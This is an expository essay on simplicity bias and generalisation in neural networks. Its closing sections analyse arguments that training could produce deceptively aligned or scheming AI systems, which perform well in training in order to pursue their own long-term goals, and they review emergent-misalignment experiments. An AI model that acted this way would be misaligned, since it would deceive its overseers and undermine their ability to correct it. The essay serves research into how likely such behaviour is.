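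The order of the data matters too. The team trained networks on chess games with either the moves or the final board first. Predicting the board from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the board takes more understanding of the position. With enough computation, the harder board-first order gave higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first networks did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead. Among the kinds of data compared, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then images. More than 99% of the information in the images looked random.

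Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn, not how hard it is to learn. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any specific new task. Later work uses the measure with some adjustments. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adds a limit on the number of parameters, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that existing estimates take too much computation to serve directly as a training signal.

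The definition also leaves out the time needed to find the program, just as Levin complexity does. The result about pseudorandom data averages over random seeds, so no single program can have the right seed built in. If the seed is fixed, the best program contains it, and the time-bounded entropy falls to almost zero even though no efficient learner could find that program. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the definition could allow only models that a given training method can reach. Their estimates already come close to this, because they measure what actual training runs found. However, such estimates depend on the architecture and the training method as well as on the data.

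## Do real networks favour short descriptions?

Some researchers draw random weights and check whether the functions that come up most often are simple. Others test whether training favours the functions that are common among random networks, by comparing trained networks with random networks that fit the same data. The tests are separate because a function with a short program can still be rare among random networks, and a common function can still be hard for training to find.

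### Random weights and simple functions

In the sample that Valle Pérez and colleagues drew in 2018, the most frequent functions were also easy to compress. The results fitted a rule of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K̃(f) is a measure of how well f compresses, and a and b don't depend on f. The rule sets only an upper limit. It says that complex functions must be rare, but a simple function may be rare too.

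In the same year Giacomo De Palma, Bobak Kiani and Seth Lloyd proved a related result for very wide ReLU networks with random weights. When such a network classifies strings of n bits, the average distance from a string to the nearest one with a different label is at least about √(n / (2π ln n)) bit flips, or about five flips for 1,000 bits. For a function picked at random from all functions, one flip is almost always enough to change the label, and for parity it always is.

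Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, found that neural networks are biased towards functions that give the same answer on most inputs. They proved that in very wide networks this bias grows with the number of ReLU layers. Such functions have short descriptions, since one can list the few exceptions. But not every function with a short description gives the same answer on most inputs. Parity, for example, can be computed by a one-line program but gives each answer on exactly half of the inputs.

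None of this showed that the preference for simple functions makes networks predict well. Researchers couldn't vary the preference much, so some other property might have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to weaken the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

They used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, each of which is a table of 128 answers. Their network had ten layers, with 40 neurons in each hidden layer, and instead of ReLU it used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the network's weights from a bell curve 100 million times for each of several standard deviations between 1 and 8. To measure complexity, they wrote each table as a 128-bit string and applied a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a family that includes gzip. The method splits a string into pieces, starting a new piece whenever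 a sequence appears for the first time, so a repetitive string has few pieces.

With a standard deviation of 1, each extra bit of Lempel-Ziv complexity roughly halved a function's probability. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

Larger weights push a deep tanh network into the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Simple functions are still favoured there, but less strongly. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but that isn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. If each extra bit divided a function's probability by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, instead of 2, a function with a complexity of 90 bits would be 2^40 times less likely than one with 40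 bits. But there are about 2^50 times as many functions at 90 bits, so together they would be about 1,000 times as likely to come up as the simpler ones.

The team trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. A learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training examples does no better than chance. The network with small weights did much better than the chaotic one on simple targets. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex ones. Over 1,000 runs per target, the network with small weights usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually settled on a more complex one.

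In another test, the team discarded any function above a chosen complexity. As they raised that limit past the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error rose steadily. The error of the network with small weights hardly changed, because it rarely learned complex functions even without a limit.

The random draws measured how much of parameter space produces each function, and the error after 64 examples reflects how much data a network needs to learn it. The comparison left out how much training each function takes, since the team trained every network until it fitted all its examples and then looked at what it had learned.

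The sampling also can't measure how rare the rarest functions are. A function that comes up once in 100 million draws fills a share of parameter space equivalent to about 27 bits. For individual functions rarer than that, the experiment shows only that they are rare, although most of the 2^128 functions must correspond to far more than 27 bits.

The pattern extended to images when the team trained fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with the size of the starting weights and with depth, both of which make a tanh network more chaotic. Here the team measured complexity by how densely the boundaries between classes run through the data, which is further from program length than Lempel-Ziv complexity is. When they scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the less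 chaotic network lost much of its advantage.

Not all networks favour simple functions, and the bias towards simplicity can be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work on networks with specially designed activation functions that make them favour complex functions, and on transformers so strongly biased towards simplicity that they fail on some noisy datasets.

### What a compressor can miss

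Lempel-Ziv compression finds repeated sequences, but a short program can produce a string with hardly any. For example, a pseudorandom function with a fixed key has a short program, but its truth table looks like coin tosses. If random networks rarely compute this function, it will fit the trend on a graph of probability against Lempel-Ziv complexity, because it is both rare and complex by that measure. It would be an exception on a graph of probability against Kolmogorov complexity, K, because it is rare despite having a short program.

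Tables of 128 bits are too small to show such exceptions, because the code for a pseudorandom function is longer than the table and the shortest description is a list of the answers. The experiment supports a link between probability and compressibility, but hardly tests whether K does better or worse than a simple compressor. Mingard and colleagues note that other complexity measures gave similar results. Sterkenburg objects more generally that any such measure is one particular computable code.

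Parity separates the measures more clearly as the number of inputs grows. Each new input doubles parity's table by adding a copy with every bit flipped. A compressor that looks for repeats can exploit much of this structure, so the number of pieces grows only about as fast as the number of inputs. Parity on many inputs is therefore simple by both K and Lempel-Ziv. Whether random weights often produce it depends on the network, and Skalse's polynomial formulas already showed how much the architecture can matter.

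### Networks that favour short formulas

Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies a small network where one can work out these probabilities. The network has one hidden layer, with incoming weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron acts as an AND-condition. A weight of 1 means an input must be 1, a weight of −1 means it must be 0, and a weight of 0 means it doesn't matter. The neuron's offset makes it output 1 only when all its requirements hold. The output layer joins the conditions with OR, and may flip the final answer.

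So every setting of the weights is a logical formula, such as "(a and not b) or (c and d)". Each mention of an input uses one non-zero weight, so the smallest possible weight norm in the first layer equals the length of the shortest formula. Musat lists this result as related to the theorem linking small weights in looped transformers to short programs. But a formula can be far longer than a program for the same function. A program for the parity of k inputs is one line long, while the shortest formula of this kind mentions inputs k × 2^(k−1) times, which is 32 for four inputs, 448 for seven, and about ten million for 20.

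Mingard drew 100 million random settings of a four-input network and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were generally much more common, but functions with formulas of equal length could have very different probabilities. Parity functions were among the rarest for their length. The most common functions gave the same answer for nearly every input.

Even copying a single input can be extremely rare. Suppose the network has seven inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the size that Mingard used in training. To copy the first input, every AND-condition must require that input to be 1, or to be 0 if the network flips its final answer. Each condition has a one-in-three chance of including the right requirement, so the function comes up roughly once in 3^128 (about 10^61) draws, even though its formula names just one input. A function that gives the same answer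 for all but one particular combination of inputs has a formula seven times as long, yet it comes up about once in several thousand draws. It is more common because many random conditions joined by OR will cover almost every combination.

Copying an input is about as simple as a function can be, whether measured by program, formula or compressor. Yet it has a tiny volume share. Ordinary networks have continuous weights and may penalise it much less.

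Mingard then trained this network on parities with a random walk over the weights, designed to visit settings in proportion to their Bayesian probability. The network eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, but never did better than chance on six or seven. For parities of up to four inputs, weight decay raised its accuracy close to that of an exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fits the data. For the seven-input parity, more data lowered test accuracy. One likely reason is that flipping any one input changes the parity, so the labels of similar examples point to the wrong answer.

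Here, the accuracy at each number of examples reflects how much data learning requires, but the failures also reflect the other two kinds of difficulty. According to the thesis, the walk failed on the larger parities because their probability was too small for it to find them in its limited number of steps.

### A shape that many networks share

The thesis also ranks functions from most to least probable, where a function is the list of labels that a network gives to 20 or 100 fixed inputs. In fully connected, convolutional, transformer and graph networks, on several datasets, the probability was roughly proportional to 1/rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Mingard proves that Solomonoff's prior has the same shape, apart from slowly changing factors, for the same reason that complexity was evenly spread in the Boolean experiment. An object with complexity K has a probability of roughly 2^-K,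 and its rank is about 2^K because about that many objects are at least as simple.

A flatter distribution guarantees errors for an idealised Bayesian learner. If the probability is proportional to rank to the power −0.8, and the learner sees the labels of half of a very large set of inputs, Mingard's formula gives an error rate of at least about 5% on the other half, even with the most favourable ranking.

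The 1/rank pattern doesn't show that networks resemble Solomonoff's predictor, because it doesn't determine which functions rank highest. Different architectures rank the functions differently. In one limiting case, a very deep network keeps the pattern while retaining no information about how its inputs differ. So although Zipf's law is necessary for good learning in Mingard's setting, it isn't evidence that the probable functions are the ones with short programs.

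### Does training follow volume?

If training arrived at each function that fits the data with probability proportional to its volume share, results about random weights would carry over to trained networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard and three colleagues, including Skalse, tested whether training does this. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.

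They trained a three-layer network about 100,000 times, each time from new random weights, on 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two classes. After each run they recorded the network's labels for 100 other images and treated that list as the function it had learned. They then used a Gaussian process, a probability model that describes infinitely wide random networks, to estimate how often a random network that fits the training data would produce each list.

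The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated. According to Mingard's thesis, one list with a single error accounted for about half of the outcomes in both cases, and the average error rates were 1.88% and 1.61%. The probabilities matched less closely for less probable lists. Training usually produced the most probable functions even more often than random sampling did.

In the 2025 Boolean experiments, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexities of the functions that trained networks would learn. They multiplied the distribution of complexities among random networks by the chance that a function at each level of complexity would fit m training examples. The prediction closely matched the results for three targets and several training set sizes, and it also captured the difference between the chaotic network and the one with small weights.

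This is good evidence that volume share predicts what training finds on these tasks. But the 2021 comparison concerns very wide networks, in which most weights hardly move during training, and it left out runs that failed to fit the training data, so it can't show what happens when the search is hard. Parity on many bits is the obvious exception, because gradient descent fails to learn it despite its moderate volume share. Hänni doubts the comparison with random sampling because of cases like this.

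Later experiments in the thesis showed larger differences on harder images. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was about as accurate overall as its Gaussian process, but the two got different images wrong. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network. Mingard takes this as a sign that the network learned features during training that random weights don't supply.

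Training can also differ from sampling even when the network learns no new features. In a chaotic network on handwritten digits, individual samples from the Gaussian process had an average error rate of 41%, while trained networks averaged about 10%. Averaging the samples would also give an error of about 10%, so training had apparently found something close to the average prediction rather than a random function that fit the data.

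### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test uses an actual network instead of a Gaussian process and draws its weights at random until they fit every training example. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried this in 2023 and called it Guess and Check. They found that the guessed networks predicted about as well as trained ones with a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They concluded that the architecture explains most of a network's ability to generalise, a view now called the volume hypothesis.

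Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang's team had drawn each starting weight uniformly from −1 to 1. Weights this large make a ReLU network's outputs large, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as every label is right, and training almost stops. With 16 images of zeros and sevens, Peleg and Hein got 83.6% test accuracy from training and 82.8% from guessing. With the standard, smaller starting weights, training reached 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class the network picks.

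They also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better with training but not with guessing, so the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, which suggests that the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

Sixteen examples is very few, but guessing soon becomes impractical with more, because coin-toss answers fit 16 two-class examples only about once in 65,000 tries, and each further example doubles the number of tries needed. In 2026 Yang and colleagues got around this with a technique from molecular simulation, and used much more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Yang's team found that in many models the typical weight setting with a low training loss generalised as well as a carefully trained one, or better. In one of their examples the effect disappeared when the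 network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They estimated how many weight settings fit the training set at each level of test accuracy by taking a random walk through the settings. The walk avoids each accuracy level in proportion to how many settings seem to have it, so it visits rare levels about as often as common ones. This let them compare counts that differ by many orders of magnitude. Some runs took more than three weeks.

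The typical setting that fits the training data gives the accuracy expected from guessing. For the simplest of the three architectures, the test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST (digits) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
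| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrank as the amount of data grew, from about 30 percentage points to 14 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. The other architectures mostly followed the same trend. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data increases.

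The convergence looks weaker if we compare errors instead. On digits, the random sampler made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. On both datasets, the random sampler was less accurate with 600 images than gradient descent was with 300. Volume share accounts for a good part of these networks' ability to generalise, but training adds something that substantially reduces the number of examples they need.

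### The effect of the starting weights

Florian Wenzel and colleagues compared training with Bayesian sampling in another way in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They drew many weight settings from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after seeing the data, and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were worse than those from ordinary training, but they improved when the team sharpened the posterior by giving extra weight to the settings that were already most probable. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a sampler that needed much more computation and found that this "cold posterior" effect came largely from data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. The effect is therefore weaker evidence against Bayesian accounts of training than it first seemed.

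In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes to see how much of a network's starting point survives training. With plain SGD, a small step size and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels whatever the size of their starting weights, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

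These networks rescale each layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant should hardly change which functions random draws produce. If SGD's chance of reaching a function depended only on that function's volume share, the size of the starting weights shouldn't have mattered either. This large spread must therefore come mainly from the search.

Other training methods removed most of the effect. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points. Well-tuned SGD, with larger steps, weight decay and data augmentation, reached 94.2% from every starting size.

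This complicates the experiments on chaotic networks. When Mingard and colleagues made the starting weights larger, they changed both the functions that random weights favour and the path that training takes, so some of the extra test error may come from the path. For the Boolean networks, the match between their Bayesian prediction and the trained networks suggests that the change in favoured functions matters more, but the experiments on images have no such check. Das and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of what their networks learned, so their results don't show whether forgetting the starting point strengthens or weakens a network's bias towards simple functions.

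### A compression account of what networks learn

Data often contain several patterns that predict the answer. A classifier that separates water birds from land birds could use the shape of the bird, or just check whether there is water in the background. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network learns whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the data. With N examples, that total is

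L(p) + N × (average log loss of p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p.

Suppose the background rule takes 200 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.5 bits per example, while the shape rule takes 3,200 bits and has a loss of 0.2. The shape rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.3 bits on each example, so it becomes the better choice after 10,000 examples. With fewer examples, the network should rely on the background.

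The team tested this by training networks to classify coloured pictures of handwritten digits as above or below five. The network could use the digit's shape, its colour, or a small watermark along the edge of the picture. Colour was easy to use but unreliable. The watermarks predicted the label very well, but using them meant memorising random patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

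In the second set of experiments, more data eventually made the networks less robust. Classifiers trained on a medium-sized set worked better on pictures with unfamiliar watermarks than those trained on a larger set.

In these results, L(p) measures how much data a network needs to learn a rule, not the length of a program. To estimate it, the team trained a network on data in which only one feature predicted the label. They then measured the area between the network's loss on new examples and its final loss, as in the simpler estimate of epiplexity. A rule is "simple" in this sense if the network learns it from few examples, so the results alone don't confirm that networks prefer short descriptions.

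The theory therefore uses the amount of data needed to learn each rule on its own to predict which rule a network will choose when several are available. This result is useful, and the prediction could have failed. But it would hold just as well if the rules that networks learn quickly had long programs. Only the watermark experiments varied something that also affects program length, which was the number of random patterns a program has to store. Larger collections of patterns delayed the switch to watermarks, as expected from both the amount of data needed and program length.

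Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already learned about shapes from other data will need fewer examples to adopt the shape rule. Such pretraining would lower L(p) without changing the length of the rule's shortest program on a fixed universal machine. L(p) is more like Ebtekar and colleagues' version of program length, which depends on what the learner already has.

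## Can program length predict what goals training produces?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates inductive bias with a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape fit the training data equally well, but when the colours are swapped, the network still sorts the shapes by colour.

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the same problem arises with goals. An AI system may do well in training because it has the goal its trainers intended, or because it has a different long-term goal and doing well helps it pursue that goal later. The two kinds of system behave identically in training. Hubinger argues that training may favour the kind with the different goal, and one version of the argument relies on program length.

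### The argument in steps

1. The training tasks are so varied that any system that does well must understand the world and what its trainers want.
2. Training ends at the simplest system that does well, whatever route it takes through parameter space.
3. The simplest system is the one whose algorithm takes the least code to write down.
4. Every candidate consists of a model of the world, a procedure for finding plans, and an objective. The first two take the same amount of code in each candidate, so only the objectives differ in length.
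5. The more complicated the trainers' wishes are, the more code the intended objective takes. But many long-term goals would give a system a reason to do well in training, and the simplest of these stays short.
6. So if the trainers' wishes are complicated enough, training favours a system with a simple goal of its own.

Step 3 uses program length, and the next two steps depend on it. Suppose the intended objective takes 1,000 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. Solomonoff's prior then gives the system with the long-term goal 2^950 times as much weight as the one with the intended objective, even if the rest of each program takes billions of bits.

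A third kind of system has the goal of finding out what its trainers want and doing it. This goal takes less code to specify than the trainers' wishes themselves, but Hubinger expects it to take more than the simplest long-term goal, because the code must still specify exactly whom or what to consult.

Hubinger supports step 2 partly with Mingard and colleagues' finding that training and random sampling tend to produce the same functions. But Hubinger leans only slightly towards this view, and gives a separate argument for the case where the result depends on the path training takes.

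A bias towards fast algorithms would count against the conclusion, since a system with its own goal needs extra reasoning to conclude that it should do what the trainers want. Hubinger thinks this bias is weak, because networks just large enough to fit their training data tend to predict new data worst. But the smallest network that fits also has the fewest weights to describe, so its poor predictions could equally be evidence against a preference for short descriptions.

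### Rewritten code and network weights

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument and separated two meanings of "simple". *Re-writing simplicity* is how short a network's algorithm would be if we rewrote it in a language such as Python. *Parameter simplicity* is how few of its weights the network needs to encode that algorithm. Hubinger uses the first definition. Carlsmith prefers the second because it doesn't require choosing a programming language, and because a network has a limited number of weights. An algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which could improve performance.

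Carlsmith then estimated how many weights a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average. Replacing "honesty" in the objective with a goal that takes one weight would save at most 999,999 weights, about a millionth of the network.

Even this figure is probably far too high. By step 1, every candidate's world model already contains the concepts needed to understand what its trainers want, so the objective only has to point to one of them. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler goal needs at most about 50 fewer weights, or one part in 20 billion. Carlsmith offers this only as a rough guide and concludes that the simplicity advantage may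 be very small.

How much saving 50 bits matters depends on how training selects for simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 weights out of a trillion are negligible. But if each bit saved doubles a system's probability, as in Solomonoff's prior, saving 50 bits makes it about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects systems this way.

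The same argument can also give the opposite result. Carlsmith questions step 4 because the extra reasoning that connects a system's own goal to good behaviour in training may need extra weights. If that reasoning takes 60 bits and the system's own goal saves 50, the system with the intended goal is 10 bits shorter, which makes it about 1,000 times as likely as the other.

### Counting functions and counting programs

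Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, mainly attack the related argument that training should favour systems with goals of their own because so many different goals would lead to good performance in training. They reply that a similar argument would imply that networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition generalised to other problems, although almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the 100 million possible problems wrong.

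Hubinger replied in the comments that this argument should count programs instead of functions. By the padding argument, counting programs favours functions that have short programs. A program that stores the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone, while a program that adds should need far fewer. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the network to learn to add.

The essay also parodies the simplicity argument by suggesting that a network could memorise its examples and give the same answer to everything else, which sounds simpler than adding. This argument also fails because the program still has to store the examples. Carlsmith likewise doubted that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant answer would be simple for a network.

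Hubinger also used this kind of counting to show that systems with their own goals could together be more likely than the intended system, even if each one took more code. For example, suppose it takes 20 bits to specify "pursue some long-term goal" and another 40 to specify which goal, while the intended objective takes 50. Each long-term goal then takes 60 bits, which makes it about 1,000 times less likely than the intended objective. But if any setting of the 40 bits gives a workable goal, there are 2^40 such goals, and together they are about a billion times as likely as the intended objective.

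Another commenter pointed out that this assumes only one other objective would do well enough in training. There might be many short-term goals that correlate closely with high reward, and we should add up their weights. If there were 2^35 of them at 50 bits each, together they would outweigh the long-term goals by a factor of 32. Hubinger agreed that the calculation left this out. The result depends on how many goals of each kind would do well in training, and nobody in the exchange had an estimate.

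### Fixed circuits

Belrose raised a more basic objection, that Solomonoff's prior and similar priors over circuits are irrelevant to training. A neural network is an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed before training starts. Training searches over the circuit's weights and never compares programs or circuits of different lengths.

Hubinger answered that restricting the calculation to algorithms of one size is easy. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, an online dialogue, does this by giving equal probability to all programs of one fixed length, so that the padding argument applies.

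This answers the objection about varying lengths, but not the doubt that weights behave like programs. Bushnaq's second conjecture would remove that doubt, but it remains unproved.

Belrose and Hubinger disagree less about parameter space. Belrose took arguments about parameters more seriously than arguments about Turing machines, though without accepting them. Hubinger was willing to count settings of the weights but said that we don't understand parameter space well enough to do it. Scherlis and Belrose later reported results consistent with the volume hypothesis. So Belrose accepts that networks may favour simple functions, though not "simple" in the sense of having a high probability under Solomonoff's prior.

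Belrose and Pope also reject the separation in step 4. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they see little reason to expect a planner that stores its goal separately. If a network's goal is just a pattern in its behaviour, the program has no separate objective whose length we could compare. One commenter objected that evolution also shapes whole organisms, yet their bodies are highly modular. That example shows that separate parts can arise without a designer, but not that a goal would be one of them.

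### What volume and search would have to be like

For Hubinger's conclusion to hold in parameter space, systems with their own goals must take up more volume than systems with the intended goal. A rough link between program length and volume wouldn't establish this if the goals differ by only 50 bits. Suppose both algorithms take a billion bits of code, but specifying one of them in parameter space takes 0.00001% more bits per bit of code. That adds 100 bits, twice the difference between the goals. In Mingard's small logical networks, even functions with formulas of equal length had very different probabilities.

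Direct measurement would also be difficult. For models as small as the one Scherlis and Belrose measured, detecting a 50-bit difference would require an accuracy of about one part in 24 million.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach the system, which Hubinger addresses in a separate argument for the case where the outcome depends on the path training takes. In this argument, a system picks up rough goals early in training, such as collecting gold coins in the current game. Hubinger claims that extending such a goal into the distant future is a small change that would improve performance at once, because the system can already plan and understands what its trainers want. If so, the change would take little search to find, because of the slope of the loss and not because the final program is short. If the change helps only after several other abilities are in place, the slope may give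 no feedback on the first steps, as with parity.

The two versions also predict different goals. Carlsmith points out that if training always ends at the shortest program, a system trained only on collecting coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, provided that's the simplest long-term goal. If the route training takes affects where it ends, we should expect a goal related to coins. Carlsmith doubts the first prediction. We could assume that training makes familiar concepts simpler to specify as goals, but that would make the intended goal simpler too.

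Simplicity could matter even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training may settle on a simpler solution that is slightly less accurate. Marty and colleagues' networks similarly relied on colour until they had enough examples to learn shape. This argument applies even if the simpler system has no long-term goal and doesn't match the intended one perfectly in training.

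### Evidence from narrow training

Since 2025, researchers have studied a related choice in real language models. When they train a model further on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, it often starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. A model that followed the narrower rule of giving bad advice only about medicine would fit the training data equally well. But a program for the narrower rule would seem to need an extra condition to recognise medical questions, so program length appears to favour the general rule.

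Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the general and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. To get the narrow one, they had to penalise changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. The general solution needed smaller weights and was less sensitive to small disturbances. In the singular learning theory examples, solutions that tolerated such disturbances had a larger volume. So the solution that needs smaller weights also seems to be the shorter program here. But experts in an earlier survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, so this match is easier to see in hindsight.

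Program length explains other results less well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each test question was to the harmful training data, using the model's internal activity before it was trained on that data. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A short rule such as "give harmful answers" doesn't predict this gradual decline.

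They also rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, although the general rule was just as short. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to surface features. A few good examples seemed to undo the harmful training almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. What is simple for a network may therefore depend on details that a short program for the intended rule would not use.

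These experiments studied patterns in a model's answers, which fall far short of long-term goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that systems have learned unintended goals in training, but that researchers had not yet seen them learn long-term ones this way.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a long-term goal before the main training. They found that when two policies earned the same reward, which one training strengthened depended on the model's initial traits. As with pretraining in Marty and colleagues' account, program length on a fixed machine can't explain this difference, but length relative to what the model already contains might.
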